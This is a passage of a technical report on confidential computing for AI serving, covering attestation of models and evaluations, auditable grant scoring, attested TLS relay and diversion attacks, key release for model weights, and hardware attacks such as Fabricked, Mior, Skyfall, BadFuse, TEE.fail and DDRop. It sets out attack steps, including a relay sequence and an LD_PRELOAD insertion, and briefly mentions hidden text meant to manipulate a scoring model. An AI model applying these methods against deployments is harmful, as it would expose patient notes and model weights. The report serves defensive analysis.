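For an evaluation, the hashes cover the model, the tokenizer, the test questions and the score. A hospital that finds its reference value for the model among these hashes knows that the score belongs to the model it will use, without needing access to the weights or the questions. Separate proofs can also form a chain. If one quote shows that fine-tuning on certain data produced a model with a given hash, and another shows the score of a model with that hash, both describe the same model.

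Training data poses an extra difficulty because it may be too large for protected memory. The program then reads single records from the operator's disk, usually in random order, and an ordinary hash of the sequence would change with the order. *PAL*M* uses a multiset hash instead. If the program reads each of n records once, the calculation is

MSH = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n)

where each factor is a hash of a record joined to its position in the dataset, and the multiplication uses the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. A product is the same in any order, so random reading does no harm. If the operator alters a record or supplies one record in place of another, the product changes.

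How much time PAL*M's measurements add depends on how much other work the machine does. The table shows times for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. "Without" means the same confidential machine without PAL*M's measurements.

| Operation | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 5.1% |
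| MMLU knowledge test, data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.6% |
| MMLU knowledge test, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Session of 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |
| One answer | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |

The paper reports 66% overhead for a single answer because it divides the added time by the longer total, although the run took three times as long. Hashing the 15 GB model took 27 seconds, which was almost all of the extra time. At that rate, the 59 GiB model from Yin and Wang's loading test would take nearly two minutes to hash. A server could hash the files in parallel, and it needs to hash them only once if the weights then stay in protected memory.

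The researchers used the Tamarin Prover, a program that checks security protocols for logical flaws, to confirm that, under their assumptions, a dishonest operator can't forge these proofs. They trust the processor, the TDX module and the GPU, and they exclude side channels and physical attacks. They also assume that the VM and the GPU agree on their session keys before the VM starts, and they don't model an operator who reassigns the GPU. The assumption about the keys conflicts with Gu and colleagues' account, in which the driver inside the running VM sets up the keys, so the Tamarin analysis doesn't settle whether the operator could switch GPUs.

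*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, applies attestation to safety tests. As Bicakci (2026) summarises the approach in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, benchmarks run inside a TEE, and outsiders can verify which model was tested, under which conditions, and that nobody changed the results. They still have to trust the TEE, but not the testing organisation's machines or staff. They also have to judge the test itself, since a good score means little if the model company trained on the questions. The MMLU rows above give a rough idea of the overhead that hashing adds to such a test.

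Bicakci adapts this approach to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but applicants and appeal boards want proof that it used the declared rubric on the unaltered proposal. When it adopts its policy, the agency therefore publishes a signed manifest with the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and server software. It enters the manifest in a transparency log, so any later change to the rules leaves a record.

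For each proposal, the software produces a signed, timestamped bundle containing the output, the attestation report, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input and the output. The signing key exists only inside the TEE. A human panel makes the final decision and records it separately.

The design has no prototype, and Bicakci gives no overhead figures. The clean-up, which removes hidden text that could manipulate the model, takes place outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat it on the original file to check that the agency did not drop a favourable paragraph. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the manifest used to judge it, so Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian. Even then, the bundle shows only that the approved model processed the unaltered proposal, not that the model is unbiased.

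### The hospital's list

The hospital needs reference values for everything in the table below. It assumes that the model company builds the VM image.

| Item | Who publishes the value | How it enters the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's security firmware | AMD or Intel | Version numbers; on Intel, also a hash of the TDX module |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | GPU attestation report |
| Virtual firmware | The cloud operator | Launch measurement |
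| Kernel, its command line and the initrd | The model company | Launch measurement or runtime registers |
| Main file system, with the GPU driver and the attestation program | The model company | Hash inside the initrd |
| Server program | Its open-source project or the model company | Part of the main file system, or a package with its own hash |
| Weights and any adapter | The model company | Model manifest |
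| Tokenizer | The model company | Model manifest |
| System prompt | The hospital, if it writes the prompt | Model manifest |
| Serving settings | The model company, after the hospital approves them | Model manifest |

Most of these values come from the model company, whose program the hospital suspects of logging its notes. The hospital can ease this conflict by treating code and weights differently. It can require all code to have an entry in a public log and either a reproducible build or an audit, possibly with an outside firm signing the reference values. It can accept a bare hash and an attested evaluation on clinical text for the weights, because they are only numbers and can't send notes anywhere by themselves. Meta makes the same distinction, stating that its private files contain no code. The separation works only if loading the model file can't run commands, so the hospital should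 refuse pickle files.

Even if all these hashes match, the server program may also read an unmeasured configuration file from a disk that the operator supplies. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this situation in Meta's system, which loaded environment variables (named settings) after the measurement. An insider could have set the variable LD_PRELOAD to make Linux load a library of their choice into a program as it starts.

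An administrator at the hospital's operator could put a malicious library on the same disk and add one line to the file. The library would run inside the server program, where it could read the decrypted notes and weights and send them over the network. The signature, nonce, launch measurement, GPU report and model manifest would all pass, because none of them covers the added line. Even without a library, the administrator might switch on request logging or point the program to different weights after the measured ones had passed the check.

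Meta fixed the flaw before launch. In the current design, software inside the VM validates each file from the host before copying it into the VM's memory, and one of the two channels for these files closes before the first user request arrives. The hospital should ask for its configuration file to be part of the manifest. Some values, such as a machine's network address, differ from server to server, so they can't be part of a shared hash. The program should accept only a short list of these values, check each one's format, and ignore everything else in the file.

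## Tying the proof to the connection and releasing keys

Suppose the hospital gets its configuration file into the manifest and every check passes. The hospital then knows what is running on the machine that signed the evidence, but it could still be encrypting its data to a different machine. The operator could forward the hospital's challenge to the genuine machine and receive the notes on an ordinary server.

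Attested TLS is meant to close this gap by combining an encrypted connection with attestation of the machine at the other end. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) set out goals and uses for such connections in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*.

### How a connection gets its keys

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In version 1.3, the two sides go through a handshake before they exchange any data.

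1. The client sends a ClientHello with a random number and gˣ, the public half of a temporary key x.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello, which contains its own random number and gʸ. Each side can now calculate the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who saw only gˣ and gʸ can't. Keys derived from this secret encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends a certificate with a public key and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
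4. Both sides derive the application keys, which encrypt the data that follows.

The client can identify the server only by its signature, because anyone can exchange hellos. In attested TLS, the confidential VM can create the signing key itself. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe how this works in Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform. For each connection, the VM generates a new key pair, hashes the public key together with the client's nonce, and puts the 64-byte result into the guest-data field of its evidence. It then embeds the evidence in the certificate. The client repeats the hash with the nonce it sent and the public key it received, and compares the result with the value in the evidence.

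### Replay, diversion and relay

In a replay attack, the attacker presents old evidence, which a fresh nonce exposes.

In a diversion attack, the connection ends at a genuine confidential VM that runs the approved software but isn't the one the client wanted. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, give two causes. No outside authority confirms who runs the server if the VM issues its own certificate, and the measurements don't include the server's host name. Whoever controls the network could therefore steer the hospital to a VM in another data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to prove which organisation owns a machine, treats diversion as a threat only if someone can physically attack the machine where the connection ends. But a hospital that must keep its data in one country would object to diversion even without a physical attack.

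In a relay attack, the data goes to the attacker. The sequence is shortest when the evidence contains only the client's nonce.

1. Hospital to attacker: a ClientHello and a nonce.
2. Attacker to genuine VM: the same nonce, over a second connection.
3. Genuine VM to attacker: fresh evidence containing the nonce.
4. Attacker to hospital: the same evidence, over the first connection.
5. Hospital to attacker: the patient notes, encrypted with keys that the attacker shares.

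The attacker can then pass the notes to the genuine VM and return its summary, so the service appears to work normally. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "endpoint-substitution relay" in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*.

Cocos AI's method blocks this version of the attack. To complete the handshake, the attacker would need the private key that matches the public key in the evidence, and that private key is in the VM's encrypted memory. CENSUS relied on a similar link when it joined its proofs on Google Cloud. In 2026, researchers and vendors began arguing over whether such a link is enough.

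### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, sorts attested TLS designs in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* by when the hardware signs the evidence.

| | Before the handshake | During the handshake | After the handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to TLS itself | None | Invasive | None |
| Changes to deployment | A certificate authority has to take part | None | None |
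| Attacks known to Sardar in April 2026 | Replay and diversion | Diversion and relay | None |

Attestation after the handshake can use an exporter, a TLS function that calculates a value from the secrets of a finished handshake. The VM puts this value into its evidence, and the client compares it with its own. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the VM, with different secrets and therefore different exporter values, so the value in the VM's evidence doesn't match the client's. A stolen signing key doesn't help the attacker, because the approved software uses the hardware to sign only the values of its own connections.

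No attacks on this method are known, but that doesn't prove it secure. According to minutes of the IETF's SEAT meeting in November 2025, Sardar had formal results only for attestation before and during the handshake. At the same meeting, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. This method attests after the handshake is complete, so a badly written program could send the notes before checking the evidence.

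### Seven bindings and a stolen key

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet analysed attestation during the handshake in a paper that ESORICS, a European security conference, accepted for 2026. They used ProVerif, a program that treats cryptographic operations as ideal building blocks and searches for message sequences that break a stated property. Slides for the paper, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, give the property in logical notation. In words:

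If the client accepts evidence e in a connection with secret x, and the genuine server issued e in a connection with secret y, then x = y.

A relay attack violates this property because the same evidence appears in two connections with different secrets. The researchers tested seven ways for a VM to bind its evidence to a connection, and none prevented relay. Four put a single value into the evidence: the random number in the ClientHello, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or the "early exporter", which both sides calculate from the ClientHello alone. The other three used the nonce with the exporter, the nonce with the public key, and all three together.

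The model covers handshakes that use temporary Diffie–Hellman keys (the gˣ and gʸ above) and authenticate only the server. The researchers started from a version with diversion already fixed, so fixing diversion does not prevent relay.

The attacks require different capabilities. When the evidence contains only the ClientHello's random number, the attacker only needs to pass that number on, as in the sequence above. When it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the private key for that connection. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a machine-written summary of the resulting vulnerability, says that obtaining the key takes physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack. The researchers add that a software bug could leak the key, or someone might supply it from outside the VM and keep a copy.

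This assumption limits how much the result should worry the hospital. An attacker who can read the VM's memory at will could take the notes directly, without relaying anything. Relay matters when only the key leaks, for example because a faulty random number generator made it predictable. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker has to obtain it before that handshake times out. The attacker would have much more time if the server reused one key for months.

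The researchers want the binding to include a shared secret based on gˣʸ because that secret belongs to a single connection. An attacker can copy or pass on everything else in the binding to another connection, including nonces, public keys and values calculated from a ClientHello. The researchers define three levels of binding, each of which implies the ones above it in the table.

| Level | Secret to which the evidence is tied | What determines the secret |
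|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffie–Hellman shared secret | gˣ and gʸ |
| 2 | Client's handshake key | The complete ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | Client's application key | All messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake |

Miladinovic and colleagues report that none of the bindings reached even level 1, and that their proposed repair, which changes the message containing the server's signature, reaches level 2. The notes need level 3 because the client's handshake key protects only its last handshake message. Evidence sent with the certificate can't reach that level because the application key doesn't exist yet. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach level 2 at most.

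### Advisories and replies

The finding entered the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, and other advisories followed. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, because these versions tie the evidence to the temporary key but not to the TLS channel.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Fault | Severity |
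|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Cocos AI | Relay; the vendor's own advisory for the same flaw | 7.8 |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems Contrast | Relay | 7.4 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI | Evidence tied to the wrong session on Intel; empty or missing guest data accepted on AMD | 9.1 each |
| 24 August | Edgeless Systems Contrast | Generated policies miss some substituted software images | 9.0–10.0 |
| 3 September | Five Privasys components | Evidence not tied to the TLS session | 7.4 each |
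| 6 September | Privasys client library | Diversion; a gap between checking and use | 7.4 and 6.3 |

The advisories rated 9.0 or higher in this table concern faults in how the software checks evidence or writes policies, so they are little evidence of whether attestation during the handshake can work. Scores for the same kind of flaw also vary. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) rates a relay flaw in a Privasys product 9.1 on version 4.0 of the severity scale, but the flaw was apparently among those rated 7.4 in September. The attacker still needs a stolen private key. Privasys fixed the flaw in versions tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27.

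The list of advisories up to September comes from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It goes well beyond the conference paper, predicting 26 more vulnerability entries with preliminary scores, eight of which developers had confirmed. It also calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because published hardware attacks have scores of only 2.5 to 5.9. That comparison is shaky, since an attacker may first need one of those hardware attacks to steal the key.

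Some developers have already changed course. On 22 July, the maintainers of a trial implementation adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived it. An IETF draft on attestation in TLS was withdrawn the next day. On 4 September, Privasys switched two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake.

Cocos AI's developers accept the finding. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but shouldn't depend entirely on that assumption. They stress that an attacker still can't forge evidence and must both break the VM's memory isolation and intercept the connection. They plan to adopt the level 2 repair first and then explore attestation after the handshake.

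Edgeless Systems acknowledged in its July advisory that Contrast, its software for confidential containers, is susceptible to relay attacks. Meta has also acknowledged the results, according to Sardar. The July slides list Meta's system, Private Processing, as using only the ClientHello's random number for binding. The September draft lists Meta's updated specification as using the nonce and public key, a change that would force an attacker to steal a key. Sardar and colleagues still consider both systems vulnerable. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without formal analysis and missed the relay attack.

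### The case for early attestation

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) defend attestation during the handshake in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, another Internet-Draft. Their design handles attestation entirely in the TLS software, which many applications share and which tends to be more secure than each application's own code. Each side knows the other's identity and state as soon as the handshake ends, so no program can send data too early. According to the draft, applications need at most new settings, whereas Sardar expects every design to require changes above the TLS layer.

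Sheffer and colleagues tie the evidence to the handshake with a value called a binder. In simplified form:

binder = F(hash of ClientHello and ServerHello, hash of the server's public key)

TLS also uses F to derive keys. Both hellos contain fresh random numbers and key shares, so every connection has a different binder. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this uniqueness stops relay attacks and that the binder doesn't have to be secret. Sardar and colleagues reply that the binder fails to stop these attacks because it contains no shared secret.

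The seven bindings in the conference paper don't include this binder, and Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation. Much seems to depend on where the TLS software runs. If it runs entirely inside the VM, it requests hardware signatures only for handshakes it took part in, so a thief with the signing key would still lack evidence for their own handshake. If it runs outside the TEE, a hostile host can submit any binder for signature. The draft requires the TEE to check that the binder matches the public key it holds, but this check doesn't help once the private key has leaked. The hospital should therefore require the TLS software to run inside the confidential VM.

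Early attestation has other drawbacks. A server sends its evidence before authenticating the client, so anyone who connects can read it. TLS also has no standard way for a server to re-authenticate later, so a long connection needs another mechanism to provide fresh evidence. Sardar and colleagues argue that most users will need attestation after the handshake anyway, and that attesting early as well only adds complexity.

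The charter of the IETF's working group, SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), requires formal analysis. As of September 2026, the dispute was unresolved, and Sheffer and colleagues' draft was still an individual proposal. The rival proposal, *Application Layer Attestation* (2026), calls for attestation after the handshake. Its first author is Sardar, the leading critic of early attestation. The two sides overlap, however, since Sheffer presented the rival proposal to the group in November 2025, and Mihalcea and Sardar worked together on the group's draft about goals and use cases.

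Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary key share, gʸ, originated inside the protected VM and holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It needs no changes to applications, certificates or TLS libraries. To counter relay, *TEE Anchor* tries to rule out key theft by proving that the machine belongs to an organisation in whose buildings physical attacks are infeasible. This wouldn't help if a software bug leaked the key.

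For now, the hospital's safest choice is to require a certificate from a recognised authority to guard against diversion, and evidence tied to the finished connection to guard against relay. Its client program should refuse to send any notes until both checks pass.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The model company has to deliver a large file, the model's weights, to a machine that may not exist yet. It can encrypt the weights in advance and leave them on the operator's disk, where they are useless without the key. A service called a key broker releases the key only after attestation succeeds. The broker has to protect only the key, which at 256 bits takes up 32 bytes however large the model is.

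In this example, the model company runs the broker itself.

1. The company encrypts the weights with a random key K, uploads the encrypted file and stores K in the broker.
2. The confidential VM starts, creates a key pair in its protected memory and asks the broker for a nonce.
3. The VM hashes the nonce and its public key with SHA-512 and puts the result into the guest-data field of its evidence.
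4. The VM sends its public key to the broker, along with the processor's and the GPU's evidence.
5. The broker repeats the hash and has the evidence verified. It compares the result with its policy, which lists the approved software, the minimum firmware versions and the required GPU mode.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts K with the VM's public key and sends it.
7. The VM recovers K with its private key, decrypts the weights into protected memory and checks them against the model manifest. It then loads them onto the attested GPU.

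The operator's network carries all of these messages. If the operator relays the evidence from a genuine VM, it receives only an encrypted copy of K that only that VM can decrypt. If it substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches the signed evidence. The VM must also recognise the genuine broker, so its measured software should include the broker's public key. Otherwise, the operator could pose as the broker and supply a key for a different model, and only the manifest check would detect the switch.

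Key release depends on the same assumption that the ProVerif analysis exposed. Someone who steals the VM's private key can decrypt K. A stolen connection key puts the notes sent over that connection at risk, but K unlocks the whole model, and the company can't recall copied weights. The VM should therefore create a new key pair for each release and delete the private key as soon as it has recovered K.

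Van Lare (2026), of the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, recommends in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that key release also replace attestation during the handshake. A broker would first attest each TEE and give a shared secret only to those that pass, which would then use it to set up their connection. A relaying machine would never receive the secret. Van Lare is right that the flaw is in the protocol and that the hardware can still produce genuine evidence. But the secret still has to reach the right TEE, and if the broker encrypts it to an attested public key, an attacker who steals the matching private key can defeat this method too. Van Lare presents the approach as following Sardar's advice, but it attests the TEEs before they connect, whereas Sardar recommends attesting afterwards.

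### How key release goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is a policy that is too broad. If the broker releases K to any genuine, fully patched confidential VM, anyone could rent one, run a program that requests K, and copy the decrypted weights to a disk. A policy that accepts any software signed by the model company is better, but it still admits old releases with known vulnerabilities and test builds that log what they process. The company should list the exact measurements of approved releases and remove each measurement when it retires the corresponding release.

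A policy can also leave out a component, such as the GPU. Automatically generated policies can have gaps too. The August advisory for Contrast describes some that failed to detect a substituted software image.

The code that applies the policy can be faulty too. Cocos AI accepted AMD evidence with empty or missing guest data, which left the evidence unconnected to the requester's key. If a broker made the same mistake, an operator could take evidence from an approved VM, attach its own public key and receive K in a form it could read.

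The broker can't guard against a party that controls it. If the cloud operator runs the broker on ordinary servers, the operator's administrators can read K from memory or change the policy, so the model company must trust the operator again. The same applies if the broker keeps K in a key-management service that the operator controls. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, who told The Register that confidential computing doesn't remove a customer's dependence on other services such as identity and key management.

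The model company can run the broker on its own premises, but then no new VM can load the model while the broker is down. The company can instead run the broker in a confidential VM at a second cloud provider, and then someone has to attest the broker before loading K into it. ANSSI urges providers to cooperate on open protocols that connect attestation with the delivery of secrets. Such protocols would make it easier to rent GPUs from one company and keep the broker with another.

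The hospital needs its own safeguard because the model company's broker protects only the weights. The company could approve a software release that logs patient notes, and the broker would follow that policy and give the release the key. The hospital can avoid sending notes to such a release by checking its measurements against the hospital's own approved list when it connects. If its stored notes are encrypted, the hospital can also run a second broker that holds the key to them. A machine then needs approval from both organisations before it can use the model on those notes.

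## What attacks on the hardware do to the proof

The hospital's broker and the model company's broker both act on evidence that a processor has signed. That evidence is reliable only if the processor measured the VM correctly and nobody else has its signing key. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published attacks that violate both conditions. Some need only control of the host's software, which the operator already has. One of the others uses $159 worth of parts.

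### What an attacker can gain

Some attacks let the host read the memory of a running VM. The attestation report is still true, because a genuine chip did start the approved software, but the notes and weights leak. The attacker has to repeat the attack on every machine whose memory it wants to read.

In other attacks, the attacker starts its own program in a confidential VM and gets the chip to sign the measurement of the approved software instead of its own. The certificates, signature and nonce are all valid, so the relying party sends its secrets to the attacker's program. The signing key stays in the chip, so the attacker has to keep a manipulated machine running to answer each new challenge.

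An attacker who steals a machine's signing key can forge attestation evidence on any computer, for a VM that has no protection, until verifiers stop accepting the key.

A single false report can harm the model company as much as a stolen key, because the attacker needs the broker to release the key to the weights only once. The attacker can also read any notes the hospital sends while the deception lasts.

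### Attacks through the host's software

AMD's processors keep a Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware uses this table to block the hypervisor from writing to a confidential VM's pages. The table is in main memory, so some of its entries protect the table's own pages. The security processor fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts, and a host that can disrupt this step controls the protections that follow.

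*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, shows how a malicious host can keep the RMP from being set up. The parts of an AMD processor exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's start-up firmware (the BIOS or UEFI), which AMD treats as untrusted, sets some of the routing rules and is supposed to have them locked, but the security processor didn't check that they were. The network also applied the rules for devices before the rules for memory when it routed the security processor's writes. The host could therefore divert the writes that set up the RMP. SEV-SNP started normally, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had left there.

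The researchers tested Fabricked on an EPYC 9135, a chip from AMD's newest generation, Zen 5. In one test they switched on debug mode in a VM that had already passed attestation with debugging off. AMD encrypts the record that holds this setting, so they could only overwrite it with data that decrypts to noise. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the right bit, which means two attempts on average:

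1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

The measured average was 1.97 over 1,006 experiments, and the whole attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The VM couldn't detect the failed attempts. Under AMD's rule, a VM's policy never changes after launch, so a verifier needs to check the debug bit only once. The attack shows that this rule depends on an intact RMP.

In the other test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a doctored VM's record. Every time, the chip then signed reports containing the copied measurement.

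AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (14 April 2026) lists the fixes and the firmware versions that a verifier should require. This report converts the version numbers from hexadecimal.

| Processors | Generation | Fix released | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 | 29, plus a mitigation bit |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
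| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

In the earlier example with three Genoa machines, the hospital required version 21 and accepted a machine at version 23. Genoa machines belong to the 9004 series, so under this bulletin the hospital should refuse that machine too.

AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, counting harm to the guest's integrity but none to its confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with a test in which the host could decrypt the guest's memory.

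Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025, eight months before the bulletin. They point out that cloud providers learn of such flaws before their customers do, because the providers have to install the fixes, even though the provider may be the attacker in this threat model.

Mior, made public in November 2026, attacks the same step. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a summary by the ETH Zurich researchers who found the attack, the host redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. Fabricked discarded the writes, but in Mior a graphics card stores the data and returns it if the security processor reads it back, as the team believes it does. Start-up finishes without errors, while part of the real RMP stays uninitialised.

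The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers switched on debugging in a protected VM in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious VM's attestation reports described a harmless image. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

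An attacker using Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable device in the server. Servers rented out for AI work are likely to have one. The team tested one EPYC 9135 processor. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but had no machine from either generation with a BIOS it could change. AMD dates its SEV firmware fix to 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December.

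The fix for Fabricked does not protect against Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. A third attack on the RMP's start-up, *RMPocalypse*, dates from October 2025. It used the processor's cache to get around a barrier that guards the RMP only at the memory controller. Since three different flaws have been found in the same step within about a year, it is unwise to assume that a fully patched AMD machine has no others.

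This doesn't show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues concentrated on AMD because AMD publishes documentation and source code, while Intel's equivalent check is proprietary. They cite a review in which Google looked for ways to attack TDX through malicious start-up firmware and found none, but complained that it lacked specifications and source code.

Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor and doesn't falsify any evidence. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache and uses a short hash of an item's address to predict where in the cache the item is. Different addresses can share a hash, so an attacker can sometimes pick up traces of someone else's data. *SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, extends earlier attacks of this kind to physical addresses and addresses internal to the processor.

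When a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, part of the VM's saved state stays in the cache. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way. To get the key, the team modified the test VM to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to stop the VM from outside at the right moment, and a known tool exists for this. AMD's microcode fix also dates from 12 August 2026, and platform firmware is planned for November.

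Because of Skyfall, a valid report doesn't guarantee the hospital secrecy on an unpatched machine. An attack that reads keys from registers could also steal the connection key needed for a relay attack.

### A stolen root secret

AMD's versioned signing keys, which keep old firmware from passing for an updated version, depend on a root seed that the chip hashes repeatedly. In simplified form:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

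Firmware at version v receives the secret sᵥ, which it can hash to compute the secrets of older versions but not those of newer ones. Anyone who learns the root seed can compute the secret of every version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that seed from an EPYC 7413, a Zen 3 chip of the Milan series. In the first stage, MilanLaunchy, they ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts its firmware. AMD had listed that flaw in 2021 without technical details. In the second stage, BadFuse, they recovered the seed because AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that store it but had not properly blocked writes.

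A thief who has a chip's seed can sign a report that claims any firmware version, so requiring a minimum version no longer helps. An update may stop further thefts, but it can't replace a seed that has already been stolen. Refusing the affected chip would help, but nobody knows which chip it is, and AMD's revocation lists can't single out individual chips. A cautious model company might therefore refuse the whole Milan series.

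Using the provider-wide key, the VLEK, does not avoid the problem on these chips. As Shen and Qin explain, AMD relies on the chip's own key to deliver the VLEK securely, so the VLEK's security depends on the same seed.

Shen and Qin call their attack software-only because an operator can rewrite a server's firmware through its management controller without opening the case. They reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD asked for an embargo on MilanLaunchy until 12 May and issued a security brief.

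AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin of 11 August, also credits Shen. It describes a way to run code on the security processor. This requires physical access, which puts it outside the threat model, but AMD provided fixes as "defense-in-depth" and gave verifiers a bit to check in the attestation report. The bulletin may concern a different flaw, because it names neither attack and its server fixes date from November and December 2025, before Shen and Qin's first report on this work.

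### Access to the memory modules

BadRAM, from 2024, was an early attack on SEV-SNP through the memory modules. A module stores a record of its capacity, and the attacker changed that record to show twice the real size. Two addresses then led to the same memory cell, so the host could reach protected memory through the second address and forge attestation. AMD introduced mitigations, and a machine can check for duplicate addresses when it starts.

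An attacker can defeat that check by creating the duplicate addresses after start-up, when the usual checks have stopped. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes Battering RAM, an interposer that does this and costs under $50. Its inventors used it to read memory in Intel's SGX enclaves and to falsify attestation on AMD SEV-SNP. It works only with DDR4, an older type of server memory.

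AMD has declined to fix a duplicate-address attack that requires access to the motherboard, saying that the attack falls outside its threat model (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, security bulletin, 30 September 2025).

TEE.fail, from October 2025, extended these attacks to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Its interposer observes memory traffic without altering it and, according to SecurityWeek, costs under $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts. The attack breaks the assumption that encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory reveals nothing useful. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same contents at the same address always give the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the data directly, but can see when a value recurs and work out secrets from the pattern.

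Shen and Qin report that TEE.fail recovered a complete Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel TDX system. Anyone with this key can certify their own quote-signing key and use it to forge quotes. On AMD, the attack bypassed ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't protect against someone physically reading the memory bus.

Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope, so AMD stated on 28 October 2025 that it planned no mitigation. An update to Intel's firmware can change the Provisioning Certification Key, but an attacker who still has the interposer can recover the new key too if the encryption stays the same.

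### Why the processor accepts old data

In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published an attack that changes the contents of DDR5 memory instead of only observing them. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that silently discards selected writes. The parts cost $159 per device when the team built ten, excluding labour and development.

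The attack works because memory encryption lacks freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads the latest value. In simplified form, the processor stores

C = E(k, a, P)

where k is the VM's key, a is the memory address and P is the contents. Nothing in this calculation depends on when the write happened. If a new write never arrives, the old C is still at its address and decrypts correctly to the old P.

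Storing a cryptographic tag calculated from the key, the address and the data doesn't solve this by itself, because after a missing write the old tag still matches the old data and the check passes. To detect the missing write, the processor would need a record of the latest version of every block, kept where the attacker can't change it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the manufacturers left out this kind of check, known as freshness, so that they could protect the large memories of cloud servers.

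On Intel TDX, trusted firmware writes blank entries when it creates a new page table, the structure that determines which physical memory a VM can reach. The DDRop attack drops those writes, so the page table keeps entries that the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's VM can then reach any address in the machine. The operator's choice between Intel's two integrity modes determines what the VM can do there.

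In the default mode, logical integrity, the researchers read another VM's private memory. They also switched on that VM's debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copied out its memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, so the VM's attestation status looked unchanged.

The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, ties each piece of memory to a key. If the attacker's VM alters another VM's data, the integrity check fails because the two VMs have different keys. On a machine that runs the approved software, this would protect the hospital's notes from that kind of tampering.

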